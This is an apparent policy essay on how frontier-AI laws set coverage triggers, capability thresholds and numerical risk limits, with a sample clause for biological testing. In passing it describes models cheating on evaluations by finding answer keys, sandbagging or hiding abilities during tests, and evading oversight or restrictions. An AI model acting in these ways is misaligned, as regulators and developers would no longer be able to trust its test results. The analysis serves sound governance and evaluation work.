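A general compute threshold can miss specialised models too. President Biden's executive order set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousandth of its general threshold. The state laws and the FRONTIER bill cover only foundation models and have no separate threshold for biological models.

### Should the line rise or fall?

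No model had reached 10^26 operations when the executive order introduced that threshold in 2023. Maldonado sees no strong technical basis for it, but *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* notes that the most capable models at the time of writing had used at most 5 × 10^25 operations, so a model above the threshold would be a significant step beyond known models. That rationale weakened in February 2025, when Grok 3 became the first model to cross the threshold.

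Counts of models above each threshold are estimates, because developers often keep training figures private. Epoch had identified more than 30 above the EU's threshold by June 2025. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass it in the coming months. For the American threshold, Maldonado cites an Epoch projection of roughly 30 notable models by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. She fears that a regime meant for a handful of systems will burden many harmless ones with compliance work. However, the projection counts models rather than companies, and one developer may release several models a year under a single safety framework. California's strictest duties also apply only to large developers.

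France and Germany pushed the EU to raise its compute threshold to ease the burden on local companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. The Commission planned to review the threshold in 2026 but set aside the criteria for systemic risk, according to an internal note cited in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). By April, the Commission had not committed to changing the threshold.

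Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. If legislators want the most advanced models examined because nobody yet knows what they can do, the threshold should rise as developers use more compute. If they want to cover every model that can help a novice make a pathogen, it should fall as training becomes more efficient. A single threshold can't serve both purposes, and the European Commission has chosen the first, since it describes updates as a way to ensure that the threshold "continues to single out the most advanced models".

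The FRONTIER bill is less consistent. It would have a Commerce Department official set the threshold to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking into account advances in algorithmic efficiency. Those advances are a reason to lower the threshold, because they allow developers to reach dangerous capabilities with less compute. But the version in the House of Representatives print allows the official only to raise it.

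### Capability as the trigger

A capability-based trigger would avoid the drift in compute by covering models based on what they can do. In May 2024, California's senate passed a version of SB 1047, the bill Governor Newsom later vetoed, that included such a trigger. That version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and also any model that "could reasonably be expected" to perform as well as one trained with that much compute in 2024.

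The second test used a 2024 model above 10^26 as its fixed baseline, but no such model existed. The first model above 10^26, Grok 3, came out in 2025, so a developer or court would have had to extrapolate from smaller models. The state assembly later replaced the test with a requirement that training cost more than $100 million. The original test had extended coverage beyond the compute threshold, whereas the cost test restricted it, because a model now had to meet both tests instead of either one.

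In their proposal for audits, Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of general benchmarks. Distilled models would qualify if they performed well enough, however little compute was used to train them. But a specialised model with dangerous abilities could fall outside the definition because it scores poorly on general benchmarks. They also warn that a slowdown in progress would leave very few systems in scope, and acknowledge that proxies such as compute, revenue and spending are often easier to administer and more predictable for companies.

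Capability triggers also take effect late, because a developer can only measure capabilities once there is a model to test. By then it is too late to impose duties on how the developer trained the model or protected it during training, so a law would need another trigger for those duties.

The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Representative Nathaniel Moran, would let the Commerce Department choose the trigger. Within 180 days of enactment, the department would have to set "capability or other thresholds" for models and developers that could pose significant risks to national security or public safety, and designate those the act covers. Designated developers would know that the law applies to them, an advantage over a vague definition.

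But the department might struggle to get the evidence it needs. In setting thresholds, it would have to give particular weight to whether a model can do things the bill makes reportable, such as evading human oversight, or poses a significant risk of doing them. Only developers of designated models have to report those things, so the department would need to know quite a lot about a model before it could require the developer to disclose that information. It could consult developers and outside experts, or start with a compute threshold, which the words "or other" allow. For an unreleased model, it would probably need some kind of early notification.

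### Revenue and spending

Thresholds based on a developer's size are meant to spare companies that can't afford heavy compliance work. They can do this well, but a small company can still build a dangerous model. Bommasani and colleagues cite the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small entity that developed a highly influential model. They also caution that generic measures such as headcount may miss leading AI companies while covering large firms in other industries that are only experimenting with AI.

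The FRONTIER bill partly answers this by counting spending on AI development as well as revenue. A developer that has trained a frontier model is "large" if, over the previous 36 months, it and its affiliates had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It would then have to publish a safety framework and pay for an annual compliance audit. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also face assessments by government-licensed organisations.

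Because each tier requires both a minimum revenue and a minimum level of AI spending, a well-funded start-up could fall outside all of them. Suppose it raises $3 billion, spends $2 billion of it on a model above the compute line, and earns almost nothing because it hasn't released a product. It would not count as a large developer, although its unreleased model could be as dangerous as a rival's and just as easy to steal. Requiring only one of the two amounts would cover this company, but it would also cover some firms with high revenue and fairly small AI budgets. It would be better to drop the revenue test above a certain level of spending, since a company that can spend $2 billion on AI can afford a safety framework.

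The bill includes affiliates so that a company can't get under the threshold by splitting itself up, but its definition of an affiliate also has a flaw. Each part of the definition requires control "through" an intermediary, without mentioning direct control. Read literally, the definition excludes a parent company that owns its subsidiary directly, so the parent's revenue would not count towards the subsidiary's total. A court might well reject that reading as absurd, but adding "directly or" to the definition would remove the problem.

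### Regulating the developer as a whole

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that developer size should be the main trigger for coverage, not just a way to exempt small firms. Their proposed regime would apply to companies that spend more than a set amount each year on AI research and development or on compute, regardless of whether a particular model qualifies. They point to financial services and insurance, where American law already regulates companies whose risky products change quickly.

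Some argue that an individual model is the wrong unit to regulate. Developers now combine several models with other software, and the resulting system's abilities depend partly on that software and on the computing power used to run the system. Some risks also come from the company itself. An employee might sabotage a safety system or steal a secret method for training models more cheaply, and neither risk depends on how much compute went into any one model.

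The Hugging Face breach shows why coverage based on the developer could be useful. A law that covered OpenAI as a company would have applied without anyone having to work out the training compute of each model involved. Such a law would also cover a large developer's small distilled models and keep applying between flagship releases.

Under a spending test, companies below the threshold could eventually build models with capabilities that had once been a reason to regulate their larger rivals. If training efficiency improves threefold a year, a training run that costs $900 million today would cost about $100 million in two years, even if chips became no cheaper. Ball and Ramakrishnan can reasonably reply that their proposal is for the new kinds of risk that the most advanced systems may pose, and that only about five to ten American companies build those systems. They also don't want entity-based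 rules to be the only rules. But if legislators are worried about the spread of a known dangerous capability, a spending test has the same weakness as a rising compute threshold.

### What a trigger can establish

The FRONTIER bill would require thresholds that separate developers whose activities present catastrophic risk from other developers. No compute or spending figure can do this. The EU Act's label "with systemic risk" has a similar problem, because it applies to a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP unless the provider successfully contests the classification, even if nobody has yet tested the model for dangerous abilities.

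Regulators can more realistically treat the trigger as a screening test. Suppose a compute threshold selects 40 models and testing finds dangerous abilities in four of them. Despite the 36 false positives, the threshold is useful if the duties it triggers are fairly light, such as notifying the regulator, running specified tests and keeping records. It would be a very poor basis for banning all 40 models.

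Models that the threshold misses are harder to deal with, because nobody examines them. This is a reason to cover developers that meet any one of several criteria, as the EU does, and to keep the heavier duties for models whose results justify them. In the United States, that could mean covering developers that exceed either a compute or a spending threshold, and letting an agency designate others based on evidence of capability. Brundage and colleagues suggest that technically knowledgeable regulators could also grant rapid exemptions, which would make broad coverage easier to accept.

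Outsiders also need a way to check whether a trigger applies. Bommasani and colleagues point to an earlier AI policy in New York that let companies decide for themselves whether they were covered. Many concluded that they weren't, or did nothing. A regulator could check compute against data-centre records and spending against a company's accounts, but it would need access to the model to verify capabilities.

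## How can a capability threshold be written so that a test can settle it?

Once a law covers a developer, it can impose heavier duties based on what a particular model can do. Developers' own safety frameworks already work this way. Anthropic describes its original policy as a set of "if-then" commitments, under which it should introduce stricter safeguards if a model exceeded a certain level of capability. A regulator can hold a developer to such a commitment only if both can tell when the condition has been met, and the frameworks' current wording often leaves that to the developer's judgement.

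### Thresholds in the developers' frameworks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) still used the April 2025 wording in late October. The framework has two levels. A "High" model needs safeguards before release, and a "Critical" model also needs them during development.

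| Threshold | Words a test could decide | Words that need judgement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic: known biological or chemical weapons | Users have a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | "Significantly help"; "serious potential for catastrophic damages" |
| Anthropic: novel weapons | A team with a stated budget and staff completes the work without a leading specialist | "Functionally substitute"; whether the weapon could do as much damage as COVID-19 |
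| OpenAI: biology, High | Help for novices, compared with the tools available in 2021 | "Meaningful" assistance |
| OpenAI: cyber, High | The model automates an operation from start to finish | "Reasonably hardened" targets; "operationally relevant" vulnerabilities |
| OpenAI: cyber, Critical | Working exploits for unknown flaws, without human intervention | "Many" systems; "hardened"; "critical" |
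| Anthropic: AI research | Models replace all its researchers at no more than five times the cost, or progress doubles | How to measure progress; whether AI "plausibly" caused the doubling |
| OpenAI: AI self-improvement, High | Comparison with researchers in 2024 | Equivalent to a "highly performant" mid-career assistant |
| OpenAI: AI self-improvement, Critical | A new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | What counts as a generation; "sustainably" |

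Anthropic's list has no threshold for cyberattacks. Its threshold for novel weapons shows how a drafter can make a vague term testable. A footnote illustrates "well-resourced team" with a programme that has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. Other footnotes explain that a "small number" of specialists might mean hundreds, and that the comparison is with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. An evaluator could recruit a team like that and run the comparison. The threshold for known weapons uses "significantly" without a footnote, so the word is as open to interpretation there as it is in the EU Code.

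A threshold with a number in it can still be ambiguous. In February 2026, Anthropic's threshold for AI research was whether AI could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the rate of progress or doubling researchers' productivity, and that twice the research effort needn't produce twice the progress. In April, Anthropic chose the rate of progress. By July it had to decide how the threshold would apply if AI sped research up while something else slowed it down.

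Even "double", one of the more exact-looking words in Anthropic's policy, can be read in two ways. Suppose "effective" compute, which counts both bigger training runs and better algorithms, normally grows ninefold a year. Human researchers then start to run out of ideas and would manage only threefold growth on their own, but AI tools bring it back to ninefold. The tools have doubled the rate of progress compared with humans working alone, because two years of threefold growth also make ninefold, but the overall rate hasn't changed. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, which is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. It concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

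Google DeepMind and Meta have used thresholds that describe outcomes. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold, quoted earlier, depends on "additional expected harm", which no test of a model can measure directly. According to the Frontier Model Forum, as of February 2025 Meta specified outcomes it would not tolerate and scenarios that lead to them, then assessed whether a model could "uniquely" enable one of those scenarios. A test can show that a model enables a scenario, but whether it does so uniquely depends on what rival models can do, so this threshold also has a moving baseline.

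Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wrote these thresholds as a legal test. OpenAI's thresholds concern harm to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, far above the figures in California's SB 53. Anthropic says it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and deals with statutory definitions in other documents, and OpenAI has a separate Frontier Governance Framework for regulatory obligations. A legislator who copied either company's thresholds into a statute would therefore adopt a definition of catastrophe that differs from the ones in existing law.

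Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, too, test scores alone don't determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. The company runs automated tests with "indicative thresholds" that it sets in advance, and may follow up with expert testing or laboratory studies. But it also relies on the "holistic judgment" of an internal Safety Advisory Group, which the company's leadership can overrule. The framework gives no details of the capability tests, as ailabwatch points out in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. An outsider who had both the framework's wording and a model's score still couldn't tell whether the model had crossed the threshold.

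### What the clause has to fix

For a test to settle whether a model crosses a capability threshold, the legal text has to specify the task, the comparison group, the tools and effort that evaluators give the model, and whether its safeguards are on. It also needs a scoring rule, a statistical standard, a testing date, and a rule for unclear results. If it leaves any of these open, a developer and a regulator can test the same model in good faith and disagree about whether it crosses the threshold.

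The task matters because "assistance" with a weapon could mean answering questions or getting a novice through the laboratory work. OpenAI's biological evaluations cover information at five stages, from the initial idea to release. The trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that a model could do very well on these while novices using it still fail to keep cell cultures alive. A measure can also be exact and still miss the ability that matters, as training compute can. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI proposes basing general capability limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, together with other evaluations. But OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between AI laboratories and miss improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning.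 Outsiders also can't verify the published values, because they depend on OpenAI's internal code.

The clause has to specify who is in the comparison group as well as what tools they have. Anthropic's example of a basic technical background is an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, so a physics graduate qualifies. OpenAI's novice has a basic *relevant* technical background, which might exclude a physics graduate. With or without a model, biology graduates will probably do better than physics graduates, and a model could help one group much more than the other.

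Evaluators can also get very different results from one model by changing the software around it. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for it on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard testing software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. A legal threshold of 80% would have covered Astra under the second test but not the first. The standard software is better for comparing models, but a threshold for dangerous abilities should normally use the better-equipped version, because a serious attacker will also look for the best tools.

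How hard evaluators try matters for the same reason. Anthropic (2026) reviewed its first year under its policy and found that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers, though it thought the risk of having seriously underestimated its models was low. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding better ways to use it. A clause can fix the tools, the number of attempts and the working time. It can't require evaluators to find a model's true maximum, since nobody would know when they had reached it.

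Safeguards should be off during tests of a capability threshold, because the threshold decides whether a developer must have them. If they were left on, the model would score low because of its filters, and the low score would then mean that the law didn't require filters. OpenAI's policy is to test a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds. If a developer plans to release a model's weights, its evaluators may also need to retrain the model for the dangerous task, as an attacker could.

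The rule for scoring a test can change the result more than the choice of model does. In June 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that the model completes half the time. METR got 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model had cheated, and it did not consider the figures robust. If a statute set its threshold at 40 hours, the scoring of cheating would determine whether the model crossed it. The right scoring rule depends on the risk pathway. In a test of engineering ability, a run in which the model finds the answer key should count as a failure, because the model hasn't shown that it can do a week of engineering. In a test for loss of control, getting past a restriction to reach the answer key may be the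 behaviour that evaluators are looking for.

The statistical standard determines how large a study must be. Suppose 5% of novices complete a task without a model and 10% complete it with one. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about 430 people per group. The trial by Hong and colleagues had about 77 per group. A developer running a study that size could easily miss a real doubling in the success rate and publish the result as reassuring.

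Finally, a test result needs a date and an expiry date. Anthropic also found in its review that it had finished one round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It could detect this lapse only because its policy fixed an interval. Anthropic then extended the interval to six months because the shorter one had led to rushed testing. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings should also state the assumptions they rely on and expire automatically when one of them fails. For a biological test, one assumption might be that nobody has given the model access to new laboratory software since the test.

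### A sample clause for the biological pathway

The following clause specifies all of these points, some of them in a technical annex. Its figure of ten percentage points follows Righetti's definition of a dangerous level of ability, described earlier. The other figures are invented.

> (1) A model crosses the biological threshold if access to it raises the share of novices who complete the reference task by at least 10 percentage points. (2) A novice is a person who holds a science degree and has never worked in a biology laboratory outside a taught course. (3) The developer shall measure the increase in a randomised trial with a control group of novices who have internet access but no generative AI. The developer shall test the model with its safeguards off and with access to the tools listed in the annex. (4) A novice completes the task only by finishing every step within the annex's time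 limit. Assessors shall not know which group a novice belongs to. (5) A result lapses after six months, or earlier if the developer changes the model or its tools in a way listed in the annex. (6) The safeguards in section X apply unless the entire 95% confidence interval for the increase lies below 10 percentage points. A developer may adopt the safeguards without running a trial.

The reference task would be a harmless stand-in, such as growing a virus that cannot infect people, because nobody should run this trial with a pathogen.

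Suppose a developer recruits 150 novices for each group. Twelve complete the task with the internet alone (8%), and 21 complete it with the model (14%). The increase is six points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1 to 13. The developer's lawyer argues that six is below the ten-point threshold and that the trial hasn't shown that the model helps at all. The regulator replies that the data are also consistent with an increase of 12 points. Under paragraph (6), the regulator's argument prevails and the safeguards apply.

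The developer can run a larger trial. If 600 people in each group produced the same percentages, the interval would run from about 2.5 to 9.5 points, and the model would be below the threshold. The main advantage of putting the burden on the developer is that the party that wants the exemption has a reason to pay for better evidence. The opposite rule, under which the safeguards apply only when the whole interval lies *above* ten points, would reward poor evidence. If 38 of the 150 novices with the model had succeeded instead of 21, the interval would run from about 9 to 26 points, and the safeguards would not apply even though the model had roughly tripled the success rate.

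The 1,200-person trial required by this clause would be very expensive. Participants in the trial by Hong and colleagues had up to 156 hours each in the laboratory. If every participant used that much time, this trial would take about 187,000 hours, and its result would lapse after six months. Most developers would probably take the option in the clause's last sentence and adopt the safeguards, so the threshold would mainly make safeguards the default, with an expensive trial as the way to avoid them. Legislators might accept that if the safeguards are cheap. If they aren't, the annex could offer a quicker way to avoid them, for example by showing that the model fails written questions that any successful novice would have to answer correctly.

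A threshold in percentage points also ignores the starting rate. A model that raises success from 50% to 60% crosses it, while one that raises success from 1% to 6% does not, even though the second multiplies the number of novices who succeed by six. Adding "or doubles the share" would cover that case, but it would require very large trials because doublings from a low base are hard to detect. The drafter has to choose which error to accept, and the clause at least makes that choice explicit.

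### "Shown to have crossed" and "cannot be ruled out"

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, then still in development, had reached the Critical threshold. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and extended its monitoring to all uses of Astra as an agent, including training. By 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* stated that the model did meet the threshold. If the restrictions had depended on showing this, they would have started 25 days later, and staff would have kept using the model under the weaker rules until then.

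The threshold's wording is also open to dispute. It requires a model to develop exploits "without human intervention", while the September announcement described Astra as doing so without a person guiding each step. The second phrase may just be a paraphrase for general readers. But an engineer who checks in twice a day intervenes without guiding each step, so a court would have to decide whether the two phrases mean the same thing.

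In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards as a precaution, without having established that the model needed them. In February 2026, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but admitted that ruling this out confidently was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, much as the policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold. This approach is sensible for a company under a voluntary policy, and a statute could adopt it by applying the duty whenever a developer cannot confidently rule out that its model has crossed the threshold.

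"Cannot be ruled out" is the better default for safeguards, mainly because developers control the evidence. They decide how much to test and when to stop, so a rule that requires proof benefits whoever tests least. But the phrase needs a limit, because nobody can rule out anything with complete certainty, and a regulator who disliked a company could always ask for one more study. Paragraph (6) of the sample clause sets that limit by specifying what confidence interval is sufficient.

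The burden of proof should also depend on the consequences of classification. OpenAI's framework calls for halting further development of a Critical model until the company has specified adequate safeguards. A mistaken halt could set a developer back by months, whereas unnecessary monitoring would be much less disruptive. A law could reasonably impose monitoring, security and reporting when a capability cannot be ruled out, and require the regulator to show that the model has crossed the threshold before ordering a long halt. Classification at the highest level needn't keep a model off the market. In October 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6.1 Terra as Critical and released it to its paying users with the protections it had built for Astra.

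### Will the test still work next year?

Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance in October 2024. It had concluded that predefined tests could miss new risks or be too strict compared with the threshold that mattered, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one. It also dropped fixed rules on how much computing power to use to draw out a model's abilities. This experience is the best evidence against writing tests into law, because it comes from a company that had tried predefined tests.

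Scores rise quickly. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Help Net Security reports 21.5% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 50.3% for its successor. Once every new model scores close to 100%, a test can no longer rank them. This is less of a problem for a threshold, which only has to separate models above it from those below. It becomes a problem when models reach top scores on an easy proxy before they reach the real threshold. If every model passes a written biology exam, for example, the exam no longer helps a regulator tell which of them could help a novice complete the laboratory work.

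A developer that trains against a public benchmark wants a high score, which attracts customers, but one that trains against a legal test would want a low score, which would spare it a duty. It could train its model to fail the reference task while leaving it able to help with very similar ones. The model might also underperform without anyone intending it. OpenAI's framework calls this sandbagging and provides for changing the testing method or assuming a cautious upper bound. The obvious precaution is to keep some versions of the task secret and let an independent evaluator choose among them. Brundage and colleagues similarly want auditors to set their own criteria, instead of just checking the ones a company has picked, and to protect those criteria from gaming.

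Even a secret test can go out of date, so the statute can fix the property that the developer has to demonstrate and leave the test to a technical annex, which an agency can revise. In the sample clause, the ten points, the definition of a novice and the burden of proof would stay in the statute, while the task, the tools and the time limit would go in the annex. OpenAI seems open to something similar internationally. In Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*, the company argues that standards can create "shared definitions of high-quality evidence".

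A change of test can still move the threshold. In May 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel weapons. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the old version covered models that could help moderately resourced teams with expert backing, while the new one requires a model to be able to replace a world-leading specialist. Anthropic called this a clarification, but a model that saves a competent team a year of work without replacing the specialist the team lacks might have met the old threshold and would probably not meet the new one. An agency that revises the annex could guard against this by running the old and new tests on the same few models and publishing any change in the results. If a model drops below the threshold only because the test has changed, the agency should have to justify that as a change in policy.

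Some thresholds have no usable test yet. Anthropic now proposes that developers who reach a threshold should make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the company recommends this for the industry without committing to it unilaterally. An argument can draw on evidence that no single test would capture, but Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. It thinks third parties should ultimately decide which arguments are adequate. For AI research, where defining "double" took two revisions, an argument judged by an independent reviewer is probably the best that a law could require for now. An argument would be a poor substitute for a trial in biology, where researchers already know how to run one.

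A law that sets a threshold for nuclear weapons capability would have to give the testing to a government laboratory, because a developer can't run a test whose correct answers are state secrets. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks out of its main categories in 2025, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

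## How much risk may remain, and can a law put a number on it?

A developer can add every safeguard that a capability threshold requires and still leave some chance that its model helps someone kill thousands of people. None of the laws described so far sets a maximum for that chance. The EU Code of Practice asks providers to define their own tiers, and California asks developers to publish their own thresholds. The federal FRONTIER bill would instead require licensed organisations to weigh a model's risks against its benefits. Regulators of reactors, aircraft and rockets do use numerical limits, so an AI law might be able to as well.

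### The limit as a formula

A risk threshold has the form

P(H ≥ S in period T) ≤ p

where H is the harm, S the severity that concerns the law, T the period, and p the highest probability allowed. With a casualty figure close to California's and an invented probability, a clause might read: "The probability that frontier models cause an incident killing more than 50 people in any 12 months must not exceed 1 in 10,000." This looks precise, but it leaves a lot open.

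A limit of 1 in 10,000 on the yearly chance of an incident is incomplete unless the law specifies whether it applies to each model, each developer or the whole industry. Suppose ten developers each offer five models, the risks are independent, and everyone only just meets the limit. If the limit applies to each model, the chance of at least one incident in a year is about 1 in 200. If it applies to each developer, the chance is about 1 in 1,000. A limit on the whole industry would hold the chance at 1 in 10,000, but someone would have to divide that allowance among 50 models and keep some for newcomers. A limit per model also rewards a developer for splitting one general model into several specialised ones. A limit per developer seems the most workable, because each developer controls all the risk its limit covers, though the regulator would have to tighten the limit as the number of developers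 grew.

The period a risk threshold covers matters because harm can take a long time to occur. Koessler and colleagues suggest 12 months, which fits the business cycle, but point out that developing a biological weapon may take several years and so fall outside that period. A drafter could instead count all harm that results from a year's use of the model, whenever it occurs.

The probability also has to reflect how many pathways the limit covers. American regulators used to allow an expected 30 casualties per million rocket launches from each of three hazards: explosive debris, toxic gas and blast. In 2016 they replaced these with a single limit of 100 per million, about the same total. An AI law that allowed a probability of 1 in 10,000 each for biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control would allow about 3 in 10,000 overall.

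A single severity figure treats 51 deaths and five million deaths alike. Regulators can avoid this by setting several probability limits along a curve. For the Dutch nuclear industry, the limit is 1 in 100,000 a year for an accident with 10 deaths, 1 in 10 million for 100 deaths and 1 in a billion for 1,000. The permitted probability falls a hundredfold for each tenfold rise in deaths, so the rule is much stricter about large accidents than a limit on expected deaths would be.

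If the limit applies to marginal risk, the clause needs a baseline. Koessler and colleagues raise a problem with baselines that include rivals' future models. A developer could argue that its own model adds almost no risk because a competitor will soon release something equally dangerous. The competitor could argue the same, and both would release their models. Koessler and colleagues also recommend stating the permitted increase in risk in absolute terms, which avoids the problem with percentages described earlier.

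Finally, because the probability is an estimate, the clause has to specify which figure the limit applies to, such as the central estimate or the upper end of the range. For example, Righetti's higher estimate for an epidemic caused by a lone attacker was 1% a year, with a 90% range from 0.15% to 13%. A limit of 2% a year would permit this level of risk if it applied to the central estimate, but not if it applied to the upper end. Using the upper end gives developers a reason to improve their evidence, but with ranges this wide it could prohibit almost everything.

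### Numerical limits in other industries

| Activity | Limit | What it applies to | Legal form |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US nuclear power | A neighbour's risk of prompt death from a reactor accident is at most 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents | One plant | A policy goal that guides the regulator |
| Large aircraft | 1 in a billion per flight hour | One type of catastrophic system failure | Guidance on a rule that says "extremely improbable" |
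| UK industrial safety | A yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable, and below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable | One member of the public | Guidance on a duty to reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable |
| US commercial rocket launches | 1 expected casualty per 10,000 launches | Each launch | A binding licensing regulation |

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set its safety goals in a 1986 policy statement. The first goal, which covers prompt deaths, is that a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' risk of dying in an accident. Americans' annual risk of accidental death was about 5 in 10,000, so the added risk should be no more than about 5 in 10 million a year. A second goal applies the same percentage to cancer deaths. Nobody can observe risks this small, so the commission later adopted subsidiary figures for events inside the plant. Damage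 to a reactor's core should happen no more than about once in 10,000 reactor-years, and a large early release of radiation no more than about once in 100,000. Meeting the figure for releases also meets the first goal, as long as such a release would kill a given neighbour at most 5% of the time. Engineers can use the records of pumps, valves and generators to estimate how often a core will be damaged.

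The aviation figure also came from accident records. According to European guidance on the equivalent rule, serious accidents had happened about once per million flight hours, and aircraft systems had caused about a tenth of them. Regulators therefore wanted new designs to have no more than one serious accident caused by aircraft systems per ten million flight hours. They made the admittedly arbitrary assumption that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic system failures, and allotted each a hundredth of that limit. The resulting figure of one in a billion per flight hour applies to a single failure, and the limit for all an aircraft's systems together is about a hundred times higher.

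In Britain, an operator whose risk falls between the two limits must keep reducing it until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. In 2001 the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, also said it regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. This is the closest existing limit to one that could be used with California's casualty figure. But it was meant for a single industrial site, where the operator knows what is stored and who lives nearby.

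Copying another industry's number would not settle how much risk may remain. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable annual probability of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion.

For reactors, aircraft and British industry, regulators put the number in a policy or guidance document and state the operator's binding duty in words. They can then revise the number without new legislation and use their judgement in unusual cases. The rocket rule shows that a binding regulation can contain a number. An analyst can calculate expected casualties from the rocket's failure record, its path and the population below, so the company and the regulator have a common basis for checking the result.

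### Conditions that AI lacks

To show directly, with 95% confidence, that an aircraft system meets the aviation figure of less than one failure in a billion hours, a manufacturer would need about three billion flight hours without a failure. Engineers instead combine the failure rates of parts that have been in service for years. If two hydraulic systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. A language model has no comparable parts with known failure rates, so engineers cannot use this method to calculate the chance that it helps an attacker.

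The design of frontier AI models also changes quickly. A reactor can run for decades with fairly few changes, so last year's record helps predict next year's. AI developers replace their models every few months, and users keep finding new ways to run the old ones. Ziosi and colleagues attribute the lack of a stable scientific consensus on frontier AI to this pace, and note that most AI risk management standards were written for narrower systems.

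Older industries also learned from their accidents. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, doubt that AI developers can rely on learning from accidents, because some harms from AI could be global or irreversible. They add that an AI system might hide a dangerous ability during tests. Physical equipment such as a valve does not behave differently when it is inspected.

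Deliberate attacks may be an even bigger obstacle to numerical limits. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission left sabotage out of its 1986 goals because it had no basis for measuring that risk. Yet most of the AI pathways that worry legislators involve someone who intends harm and can change plans when a safeguard blocks them. The nuclear precedent therefore supports numerical limits on the risk of accidents much better than on the risk of biological terrorism or cybercrime.

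Some of the missing evidence exists but is split between companies and governments. Koessler and colleagues explain that companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments hold intelligence on malicious groups and on society's weak points. A developer asked to estimate the risk on its own will have to guess at what governments know.

### Using a risk limit to set capability thresholds

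Koessler and colleagues still think risk thresholds are worth having. A risk threshold concerns the harm itself, so a large but harmless model wouldn't exceed it. The same unit, such as expected deaths, can be used for cyberattacks and biological weapons, which makes it easier to spend safety budgets where they reduce the most harm. A threshold also gives a risk estimate some consequence. Without one, a company can estimate its risk, file the result and carry on. And a threshold doesn't prescribe particular safeguards, so developers are free to find cheaper or better ones.

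Their main argument against risk thresholds is that the estimates are unreliable, and a strict limit makes this worse by giving companies a reason to produce low estimates. They suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies ask different assessors about each step. For example, one person would estimate how easily an attacker could obtain a pathogen, and another would estimate the chance of releasing it. Splitting the steps would make it harder to aim for a low total, although whoever combines the estimates could still choose a method that produces one.

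Another objection is that general-purpose models, like electricity, have countless effects that their makers can't foresee or fairly be held responsible for. Koessler and colleagues reply that the regulator can specify which effects count. They consider a limit most justified where a single event could cause large-scale harm and no company further down the chain could be held accountable. It is also hard to agree on how much a life is worth or how cautious to be, but they argue that companies already make these choices implicitly every time they release a model.

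Under one proposal, risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them. A regulator would first set a limit on risk, then use a risk model to work out what level of capability would push risk above that limit. That level would become the capability threshold, and developers would mainly test against it.

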